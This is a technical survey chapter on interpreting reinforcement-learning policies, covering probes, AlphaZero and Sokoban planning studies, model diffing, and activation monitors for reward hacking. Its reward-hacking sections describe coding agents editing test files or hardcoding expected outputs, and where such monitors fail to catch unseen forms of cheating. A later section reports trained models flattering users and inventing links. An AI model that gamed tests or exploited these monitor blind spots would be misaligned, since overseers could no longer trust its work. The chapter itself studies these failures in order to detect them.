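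## Probing what the network represents

The methods described so far use a policy's inputs, its outputs or the rewards that follow its actions. Anyone who has the network's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers usually examine these with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept, such as "the caller has given a date", from the activations. The most complete evidence comes from a game-playing agent, while most of the work on language models looks for signs of cheating.

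### How to train and check a probe

For an assistant, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a concept and a rule for labelling situations with it.
2. Run the policy for many conversations, and at each step record the label and the activations h of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, p = σ(w · h + b), where w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.
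4. Test it on conversations that supplied no training data.
5. Compare its accuracy with what a similar classifier achieves on meaningless labels and on an untrained network.
6. Change the activations along the direction that represents the concept, and check whether the policy's behaviour changes as expected.

The classifier is small and linear because a large one could learn to compute the concept from raw information about the input. Its success would then show little about what the policy had computed.

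The fourth step requires whole conversations because the steps within a conversation are so alike. If a caller wants an Italian restaurant throughout a 20-step call, a probe trained on ten of those steps can recognise the rest from the caller's name or phone number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) avoids this problem with language models by keeping all the activations from one question in the same part of the data. Correlated steps also reduce the number of independent examples. For a concept that stays fixed during a call, 1,000 steps from 50 calls provide only about 50.

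Hewitt and Liang introduced the test with meaningless labels, called a control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to identify a word's part of speech, the control task gives each distinct word a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, gives their measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

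A probe that learns random labels almost as well as the real ones has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that the network represents the property. For a booking assistant, a control task could give each restaurant a random label. Each label has to be tied to something that recurs, because no probe could predict a new random label for every call.

Selectivity can also be low because the activations identify the word, which gives a probe most of what it needs to predict the random tags in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

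A probe may read simple concepts quite well from an untrained network with the same structure as the policy but random weights, because that network still passes on much of its input. Only the improvement over this baseline can result from training. A probe that receives the raw observation instead of activations provides a similar baseline.

### Presence, use and planning

Suppose a neural network implements the booking assistant from the first section, for which the speech recogniser's confidence matters only if the caller has given a date. A probe might still read that confidence perfectly in every call, including calls without a date, where the policy doesn't use it to decide whether to book.

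Changing a representation inside the network can show whether the network uses it. If changing the network's record of confidence from "no" to "yes" raises the probability of booking from 0.2 to 0.9 in calls with a date, the choice to book depends on that record. The same change should have no effect in calls without a date.

Neither result shows that the assistant plans. The assistant's question about the date may lead to a booking three turns later, but a policy can learn to ask such questions without representing the later booking. To show planning, researchers would need to find activations that represent later actions, find evidence that the network evaluates those actions, and show that altering the representation changes what the assistant does later.

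### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an early large study of a reinforcement learning system, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested mainly whether human chess concepts were present in the network. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The team fitted linear probes for many concepts, from a passed pawn to an overall evaluation of the position, at every block of the network and at many points during training, to find out what the network learned, when, and where.

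The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the network's input. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed in much the same way. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. Material (the pieces each side has left) mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important much later.

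McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation, not causation. The researchers also looked only for concepts people already had. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for new concepts, kept those another network could learn, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested all three claims on one agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no separate model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It had three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from step to step, and it updated them three times before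 each move. Each layer held 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never"

Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could get them by letting each game finish. Each main probe used only the 32 numbers for one square, so it had just 160 weights for the five possible answers. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, which gives rare and common answers equal importance. The probes did far better than probes given the raw observation. Including the neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about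 what will happen at each square in the matching place in its memory.

When Bush and colleagues plotted the probes' predictions for all the squares together, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network started with an obvious route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also held the player still for the first five steps of a game, giving the network 15 extra updates, and the probes became steadily better at predicting its later moves. This is good evidence that the network refines something during those updates. The evidence that it *evaluates* routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples like the rejected route.

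To test whether the routes affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At each step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route. Until the agent made its first move along the long route, they also added the weights for that move's direction at the start of the route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of random probes, scaled to a similar size.

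| Layer | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly worked better, especially in the last layer. The random ones sometimes succeeded too, and their results varied widely (the standard deviation was 38 percentage points for the player's route in layer 3). Perhaps disturbing the short route in almost any way is occasionally enough to make the agent avoid it. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

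Bush and colleagues also examined the agent after every million steps of early training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its routes well. This fits their account, although the benefit and the probes' accuracy could both have increased simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than accurate probes alone would provide, but it depended on a convenient setting. Sokoban is fully visible and has no randomness, the network's memory has the same layout as the board, and the probes' labels come from the agent's later moves. An assistant's later actions depend partly on what the user says next, so a probe for "will book within three turns" has to predict what the user will say as well as what the policy will do.

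### Choosing a direction to change

Bush and colleagues intervened with the probe's own weights, and it worked. This isn't always safe, because a classifier's weights may serve to cancel out irrelevant variation. Suppose that c is 1 if the caller has given a date and 0 otherwise, n is the length of the call, and a network stores two activations:

h₁ = c + n  and  h₂ = n

A probe with weights (1, −1) detects dates perfectly, since h₁ − h₂ = c. If dates are equally common in short and long calls, the average activations for calls with and without a date differ by (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises c by 1 and leaves the length unchanged. Adding the probe's weights instead raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so c rises by 2 and the apparent length of the call falls by 1. If the assistant then behaves differently, the change in apparent length might be the cause.

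For this reason Mehrafarin and Konstas build their directions from averages. Their study uses two instruction-tuned language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 25 reasoning tasks, and doesn't examine reinforcement learning. They have the model answer a question with written reasoning and save its activations at every word. They then ask for an answer without reasoning, and replace the last activation before the answer with a saved one. If the answer is now right, they label the saved activation "recovering". The label therefore describes the activation's effect in another run, not what was happening when the model produced it.

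A linear probe could predict this label on new questions, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUC is the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on one task also worked on others, though less well. For Llama, the average AUC was 0.71 when the two tasks were of the same type, such as two logic tasks, and 0.65 when they were of different types.

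Turning the last activation towards a direction built from the same question's recovering and failed activations raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, but turning it towards the average direction for the whole task left accuracy at 46%. So even if one probe can detect a property across many questions, there may not be one direction that controls behaviour across them. However, the test of the average direction was harsh, because a full turn replaces the activation's original direction, including any information it held about the question. The researchers also used the correct answers to sort the activations, so some of the question-specific directions that produced the large gain may simply carry the answer.

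### Monitors for reward hacking

The main practical use of probes on language-model agents has been to detect reward hacking while it happens. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on written examples of reward hacking, and made control versions with ordinary instructions. The hacking was therefore in the training examples, and the models didn't discover it by pursuing a reward. (An appendix names GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as the fine-tuning method, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.)

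Their monitor passes the activations of the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, which represent them as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A linear classifier then gives each token a probability of hacking, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5. The team tested it on new versions of the models, fine-tuned on data with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and scored its alarms against GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

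F1 scores like these are difficult to judge without knowing how common the hacks were. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. The classifier was also trained on labels that identified which version of the model had produced an activation, whether or not that answer contained a hack, so it might respond to any consistent difference between the two versions, such as writing style.

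In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was high at the start of the written reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that signs of hacking often appear early. But a classifier that recognises the fine-tuned version could also give a high estimate from the first few words, before the model had selected any particular hack.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels individual attempts instead. Its dataset contains 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and running tests. In some attempts, the agent could edit the test file. In the others, it could edit only its solution but could still cheat by printing the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 judged most attempts from the finished files and test results, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest. The test set used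 315 problems absent from training, and the AUC compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem.

Their best monitor that uses only activations during writing scores every token from two layers and averages the eight highest scores. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only 22 features of the finished files, and with a "self-report" probe. The probe requires running the model again on the finished files, a question about whether it responded truthfully, and the fixed answer "Yes". The last two columns show the share of cheating each monitor detects when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% or 0.1% of honest attempts.

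| Monitor | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the files | 0.985 | 75% | 44% |
| Activations during writing | 0.987 | 92% | 79% |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 91% | 86% |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 99% | 92% |

The first two monitors have almost the same AUC but detect very different shares of the cheating. This is partly because the AUC compares attempts within a problem, while the other columns use one threshold for all problems, as a real monitor would have to. The activations were less useful when the agent could edit the tests. In that setting, at a 1% false alarm rate, they detected 71% of the cheating, while the file features detected 93%.

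### What a monitor learns from its labels

Jiang and colleagues also trained their monitors to detect only successful cheating, meaning attempts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. When the agent could edit the tests, these monitors detected successful cheating well, but the activation-based ones often ranked cheating in general below honest work, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. Most attempts to cheat had failed and so counted as negative examples. The monitors had learned to distinguish successful cheating from everything else, and failed attempts resembled it less than honest code did.

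Monitors may also fail on forms of cheating that are missing from their training data. Jiang and colleagues trained several versions of a monitor only on attempts in which the agent could edit the tests, then evaluated them on attempts in which it could not. The versions differ in how they combine the activations of different tokens.

| How the monitor combines tokens | Trained on editable tests only | Trained on both kinds |
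|---|---|---|
| Eight highest token scores | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Learned weights | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Last token only | 0.592 | 0.995 |

The choice of version hardly matters when the training data includes both kinds of cheating, but when one kind is missing, it determines whether the monitor is useful or barely better than guessing. Tests on familiar cheating alone could not have shown which version would transfer.

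These results don't show that such a monitor detects an *intention* to cheat. The agent had permission to do what it did, because the main prompts told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and the prompt for uneditable tests explicitly said that recognising the example inputs would count as success. The labels also describe the finished files, so a monitor can perform well by recognising such code as the agent writes it.

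Jiang and colleagues converted the activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary to make them readable. In attempts where the agent couldn't edit the tests, cheating raised the scores of words such as "hardcoded", "expected" and "testData", and lowered those of "candidate" and "iterate". A classifier using only 19 of these scores reached an AUC of 0.988. However, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, so the scores may have reflected words already in the code. In a later set of solutions, a similar classifier still reached 0.969 on code that contained none of the obvious words. The activations therefore represent the shortcut even when the code doesn't name it, but they don't necessarily represent any reason for taking it.

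A monitor could reveal more about intentions if it worked before the cheating began. The activation monitor had an AUC of 0.917 halfway through the agent's final turn and 0.794 after a tenth of it. But by then the agent was usually about halfway through the whole attempt, and its earlier turns could already contain failed shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues measured how early the monitor worked relative to the end of the turn, not the start of the shortcut.

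### Memory and the user's goal

Everything the Sokoban agent remembers at a given moment has to be in its recurrent memory. A language model instead keeps separate activations for every token of the conversation, and its attention layers can retrieve information from any of them. A probe at the latest token might therefore fail to find the caller's date, even though the model will retrieve it from the first message when it writes the booking call. A failed probe shows only that the information is absent from the activations it examined or stored there in a form it can't read. Examining every token helps, but in a long conversation it also gives the probe many more chances to find a coincidental pattern.

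The most interesting concept to probe for in an assistant is often the user's goal, which can't be observed directly. When users are simulated, as in *τ-bench*, the hidden instruction given to each one can serve as the label. But a probe trained on these labels may learn how simulated users phrase each kind of request, and fail on real people. Real users could state their goals afterwards, though these labels would be reliable only if users remembered their goals accurately and the goals hadn't changed along the way.

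A probe can correctly read what the policy represents and still be marked wrong if the label records the caller's true goal. Suppose that a caller wants Saturday, the assistant has interpreted the request as Friday, and a probe reads "Friday" from its activations. The probe disagrees with the label because the assistant has misunderstood the caller, which is the case an engineer would most like to find. Comparing the probe's reading with the date the assistant goes on to book would help to separate the probe's errors from the assistant's. Changing the activations so that the probe reads "Saturday", then checking whether the booking changes too, would help more.

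The label can also contain information that the policy has not yet received. If the caller hasn't mentioned a day, the network cannot represent the right one except by guessing. A probe may still beat chance because most callers want Saturday. The older dialogue managers largely avoid these difficulties. Liu and colleagues' manager for restaurants and films computes an explicit probability for each candidate date, so an engineer can read its estimate without a probe.

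### Rare events and false alarms

When a behaviour is rare, even a monitor with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant cheats in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and the activation monitor performs as well as it did in Jiang and colleagues' main test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would find 92 of the 100 but also flag 999 honest conversations, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. With a stricter threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it would find 79 and flag about 100 honest conversations, so a little under half of the alarms would be real.

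Those calculations assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same in use. Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the sentences that encouraged cheating. With uneditable tests, cheating fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 out of 4,000. The activation monitor, set to the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main test, caught 27 of the 37 and flagged only 0.1% of the honest attempts, about four. The result is encouraging, but 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

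With editable tests, the agent still cheated in 19.5% of attempts, and the same threshold flagged 3.0% of the honest ones. At that false-alarm rate, the 4,000 attempts with uneditable tests would have produced about 119 false alarms instead of four. A company would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own assistant's ordinary conversations, and it would need thousands of conversations to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.3%.

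### Policies that continue to train

Further training changes the activations, and a probe fitted to an earlier version may no longer read them correctly. Jiang and colleagues measured the average difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions in the original Qwen3-8B and in 71 versions trained further with reinforcement learning. They converted the activations to word scores and compared the differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity to the original was 0.95 over the tokens of the code and 0.61 at the single token that the self-report probe reads. This suggests that a monitor stays useful longer at some places in a network than at others, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because averaging over hundreds of code tokens also removes noise.

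They also checked the activation monitor on the policy's own attempts during reinforcement learning, in runs where the monitor's score lowered the reward. (A later section covers the risks of training against a monitor.) The AUC was 0.999 in the first 20 steps of training and 0.94 in steps 61 to 120. The later figure has a wide uncertainty interval, from 0.79 to 1.00, because the passing attempts by then contained only 36 cases of cheating. Checking or refitting a probe requires new examples from the current policy, which become harder to find as training makes the behaviour rarer.

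## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Suppose an update to the booking assistant goes live and the assistant stops reading bookings back to callers. If the company kept the old weights, it can run both versions on the same calls and confirm that training made the difference. The comparison would not show what changed inside the network. It also would not show whether training taught the assistant something new or just made an occasional behavior more frequent. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from small language models that learned mathematics or games.

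### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Many researchers describe such changes with sparse autoencoders. The method relies on the hypothesis, set out in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and represents more concepts than that space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a long list of such directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the text on which it is most active.

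Training separate dictionaries on the old and new models does not allow a feature-by-feature comparison. Feature numbers are arbitrary, because swapping features 7 and 12 along with their weights leaves the dictionary's output unchanged. Feature 7 might stand for dates in one dictionary and apologies in the other. Matching up the features afterwards only partly helps, since two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently. The old model's dictionary might have a single feature for dates, while the new model's has one for dates the caller mentioned and another for dates in the database. The single feature would then seem to have disappeared during reinforcement learning even if the model had not changed.

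Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and pool one layer's activations from all of them. They then train a single dictionary on the pool. For an activation vector x, the calculation is

x̃ = (x − μ) / s

z = TopK(W_enc · x̃ + b_enc)

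x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where μ and s are the mean and scale of the pooled activations. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so z lists the strengths of the few active features. Column f of W_dec is the direction of feature f, and training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x̃. The researchers then freeze the dictionary and encode every checkpoint with it. The average strength of feature f over N examples at checkpoint t, and its drift between the original model and the final checkpoint T, are

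ā_f(t) = (1/N) · Σ_i z_{i,f}(t)

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

If a feature for reading back a booking averaged 0.30 before the update and 0.05 after it, its drift would be −0.25.

Pooling gives the method a chance to detect new features, because a dictionary trained only on the original model would have no entry for a concept that appeared later. A concept that occurs rarely, or only in the last checkpoint, may still get no entry because it contributes little to the reconstruction error. The abstract mentions a synthetic benchmark with known features, which could have tested this, but the paper reports no results from it.

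Another solution is a crosscoder, which gives each model its own encoder and decoder but makes them share one list of features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compare the size of a feature's decoder weights in the two models to see which model the feature belongs to. A share of 0.5 means the models use the feature equally, and most features were close to 0.5. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the approach to compare two models with different designs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

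### What changed in a small mathematics model

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, over 600 steps of GRPO training on mathematics problems. They used a dictionary of 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

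The features that grew stronger mostly respond to layout: arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. The features that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. Training runs with other algorithms changed the features in broadly similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.42.

This describes only part of the network's activity. The dictionary does not reproduce about half of the variance in the activations (0.521 at the start and 0.539 at the end), so a change in that half would go unnoticed. The drift measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Features for layout may be unusually prominent there, and the measurements could miss a feature that matters only in the middle of a calculation.

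### Steering the original model

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Du and colleagues steered the original model. Steering adds chosen directions to the activations while the model writes. If S is the set of strengthened features and α is the strength of the intervention, the altered activations are

x′ = x + α · Σ_{f ∈ S} W_dec[:, f]

Training rewarded a correct answer only if it was inside a particular wrapper, such as an answer tag. The researchers therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer and the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper.

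| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At the best strength, steering nearly quadrupled strict accuracy, while random directions did not produce the same peak. Most of the improvement came from putting answers in the required tag. In one example, the original model correctly worked out the answer, 7, but lost the mark because it left out the tag. The trained model did much the same arithmetic and included the tag. The paper's confidence intervals imply a test of 120 questions, so lenient accuracy rose from 33 correct answers to 40 with steering and 37 with training, which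 could easily be chance.

According to the abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reinforcement learning, but no table in the paper gives this figure. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and 0.125 with training, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. This result uses the best of four steering strengths, so it probably overstates the method's benefit slightly.

The researchers found that progress had stalled only because the training schedule kept reducing the size of each update. When they continued for 2,000 steps without that reduction, strict accuracy reached 0.408, and almost every answer had the wrapper. Steering recovers only about 40% of this model's gain. Lenient accuracy also rose, from 0.300 to 0.408. If the test again had 120 questions, as the figures suggest, that is 13 more correct answers. Better use of the wrapper can't explain this increase,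 which is modest evidence that the model's arithmetic improved.

Results for a set of arithmetic features also support the distinction between features that are necessary for a behaviour and features that are enough to produce it. Removing the arithmetic features from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of format features made almost no difference. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, whereas training raised it by about 0.34. The trained model keeps them active throughout its answer, and adding a fixed amount along their directions doesn't reproduce this.

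### A game where layout is not the explanation

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 legal positions. To check the effect of format, they forced the untrained models to use the required template. These models chose the best move 0.4–8.0% of the time, compared with 27–76% for the trained ones, so most of the gain came from something other than learning the format.

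However, the concepts the researchers could read from the network did not change. Linear probes perfectly detected whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. For strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, their AUC was 0.861 before and 0.856 after. The prominence of each concept did change. In a middle layer, the stage of the game separated the positions much more clearly after training, while whose turn it was became less dominant.

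To find which layers determine the network's move, Nagar and Tan ran it on one position and replaced its activations with those from another position that had a different best move. In layer 25 of 28, this switched the network's choice to the other position's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. The same replacement in earlier layers had no effect. Activations from an unrelated position, used in layer 25, caused the switch in 12 pairs. The most noticeable change in the middle layers may therefore not be what produces the better moves.

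Nagar and Tan conclude that the gains come from heavier use of information already in the prompt. Their results on other tests support this. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board appeared as a text diagram instead of a description, and the models chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only a little over half the time. But choosing a good move still requires combining the available information, and Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that their measurements would miss a computation in the written reasoning.

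### One direction in each weight matrix

Instead of activations, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original values from the trained ones and split the difference ΔW into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

They kept only the largest part, σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. This part has rank 1, so it responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v₁, by adding one direction to the output, u₁. This resembles steering, except that the amount added depends on the input. The model receives hundreds of these parts, one for each matrix.

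The resulting models performed almost as well as the fully trained ones, and some did better. Models trained on example answers instead needed many more parts. Cai and colleagues report that the rank-1 change recovers over 99% of the performance gains, but they calculate this by dividing the reduced model's accuracy by the full model's. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a reduced model that scored 79.2% would have 99% of the full model's accuracy but 92% of the gain.

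The largest part also changed steadily enough during training to help predict the final model. Extrapolating its course from the first 40% of one training run gave a model that averaged 53.3 over six benchmarks, just below the fully trained model's 53.4. An engineer could use this to anticipate the result of a run, but a compact change in the weights doesn't by itself explain the model's behavior. To learn why the booking assistant stopped reading bookings back, an engineer would still have to find out which inputs match v₁ and what u₁ does to the later layers.

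### Old abilities or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if the trained model outperforms the original at one attempt but not at a large k, training has mainly made existing solutions more likely. If the trained model solves problems that the original can't solve in the same large number of attempts, its abilities have grown.

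A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that original models catch up with trained ones, and sometimes overtake them, when both get many attempts at each problem. Du and colleagues report a similar small result for another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They retested the original model on 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but that the trained model got right. With random sampling, a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, eight attempts solved 78% of the problems, and 64 solved all 29. However, these problems are easy, and a correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound.

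Prompting can have a similar effect. In Du and colleagues' tests, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the way to the trained model's 0.614.

Standard training may also struggle to find entirely new solutions. If all of GRPO's attempts at a problem fail, each one has an advantage of zero, so the problems that most need a new approach contribute nothing to training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a curriculum, in which the training problems follow a planned order of difficulty, can overcome this limit. Du and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

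In a newer experiment, reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) located the difference more exactly. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers to 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and at each position compared the model's most probable token with that of a version trained by GRPO. The original model wrote each token except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two differed, where the researchers used the trained model's choice.

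| How the answer was written | Correct per attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.00% |
| Original model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, using the original model's top token where the two differ | 14.74% |
| Trained model's token where the two differ | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90% of the gain, and using its habitual first word recovered about a third. The original model could evidently write most of a good solution once the important choices had been made for it. But the trained model made those choices, so the result doesn't show that the original could have made them. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the original model's likely answers likelier without training it. This sharpening didn't consistently improve results on AIME, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that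 reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's probabilities.

A model's answers can become less varied as they become more accurate. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any solution. Whether an ability seems new depends on the number of attempts and the length of the task. Suppose an assistant needs ten correct steps to complete a booking and gets each one right with probability 0.5. It completes about one booking in 1,000, and 64 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, it completes about 35%. The model could already do every step, but someone testing whole conversations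 would reasonably call this a new ability.

### Tracing a change to the training data

None of these comparisons explains why training produced a particular change. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what a model will learn from its training data. They used Dolci, a public dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely without having the model generate its own attempts. DPO is closely related to reinforcement learning, but the results may not apply to an agent that learns by trial and error.

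The researchers encoded both answers in each pair with a sparse autoencoder and grouped related features. Within each group of similar pairs, they measured how much more often the features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset to predict how training would change the model's answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58).

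Some of the predictions were of behaviour no developer would want. In some pairs in the data, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model did become less likely to refuse such requests. It also became more likely to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics and to add links, most of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

A good prediction does not prove that particular examples caused a behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the examples associated with one of these habits, questionable fan fiction, the model still learned it. They found many more examples of it in the data for an earlier stage of training, and suggest that related examples in the preference data had strengthened it. They also tried to suppress four narrow habits by changing the training in other ways, but only the habit of inventing links fell by a statistically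 significant amount.

### How far this applies to assistants

Du and colleagues saw layout features strengthen in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests gave clear results only for the smallest. Nagar and Tan limit their conclusions to small models and one game. In both studies the model answers a single question with a checkable solution, whereas an assistant has to find out what the user wants and may change a database along the way. The length of training also matters, since Du and colleagues' conclusion shifted when they trained for longer. It would be unwise to infer from 600 training steps on a small model that a heavily trained commercial assistant has learned little beyond presentation.

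The study of preference data uses models that are closer to a deployed assistant. They answer ordinary user requests, and those in the refusal experiments have 7 to 70 billion parameters. But the study doesn't cover tool calls or long conversations.

The methods carry over to assistant systems better than the results do. In tool-calling assistants, the syntax of the call is the counterpart to the answer wrapper, because a call with one misplaced bracket fails even if the assistant picked the right tool and date. A team could score each call twice, once as written and once after repairing its syntax. If training improved only the first score, the assistant has learned to write valid calls but not to make better decisions.

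To find out why the booking assistant stopped reading bookings back, the engineers could first run the old version many times on the same calls. If it sometimes skipped the read-back, training may only have made an existing habit more common. The engineers could then train one dictionary on both versions, steer the old version along the features that changed, and check whether the read-backs stop. Reversing the change in the new version should bring them back. If both tests succeed, they would show that these features control the behaviour, but not why training changed them. The cause could be as simple as a small penalty for each extra turn, and the engineers would have to retrain without the penalty to find out. A habit that spreads over many turns may also be hard to detect at any one token, so it can help to study whole episodes, as researchers did with the Diplomacy training run described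 in the next section.

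## Describing behaviour across many episodes

If an updated booking assistant has stopped reading bookings back, the change shows only across hundreds of calls, because the assistant might have had a good reason to skip the read-back in any one of them. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that answers 10% of requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". The song is fine each time, so only its frequency needs explaining. Researchers describe patterns like this by selecting revealing moments, rewriting the policy in a readable form, measuring a chosen habit, or searching transcripts for habits that nobody thought to look for.

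### Choosing which moments to show

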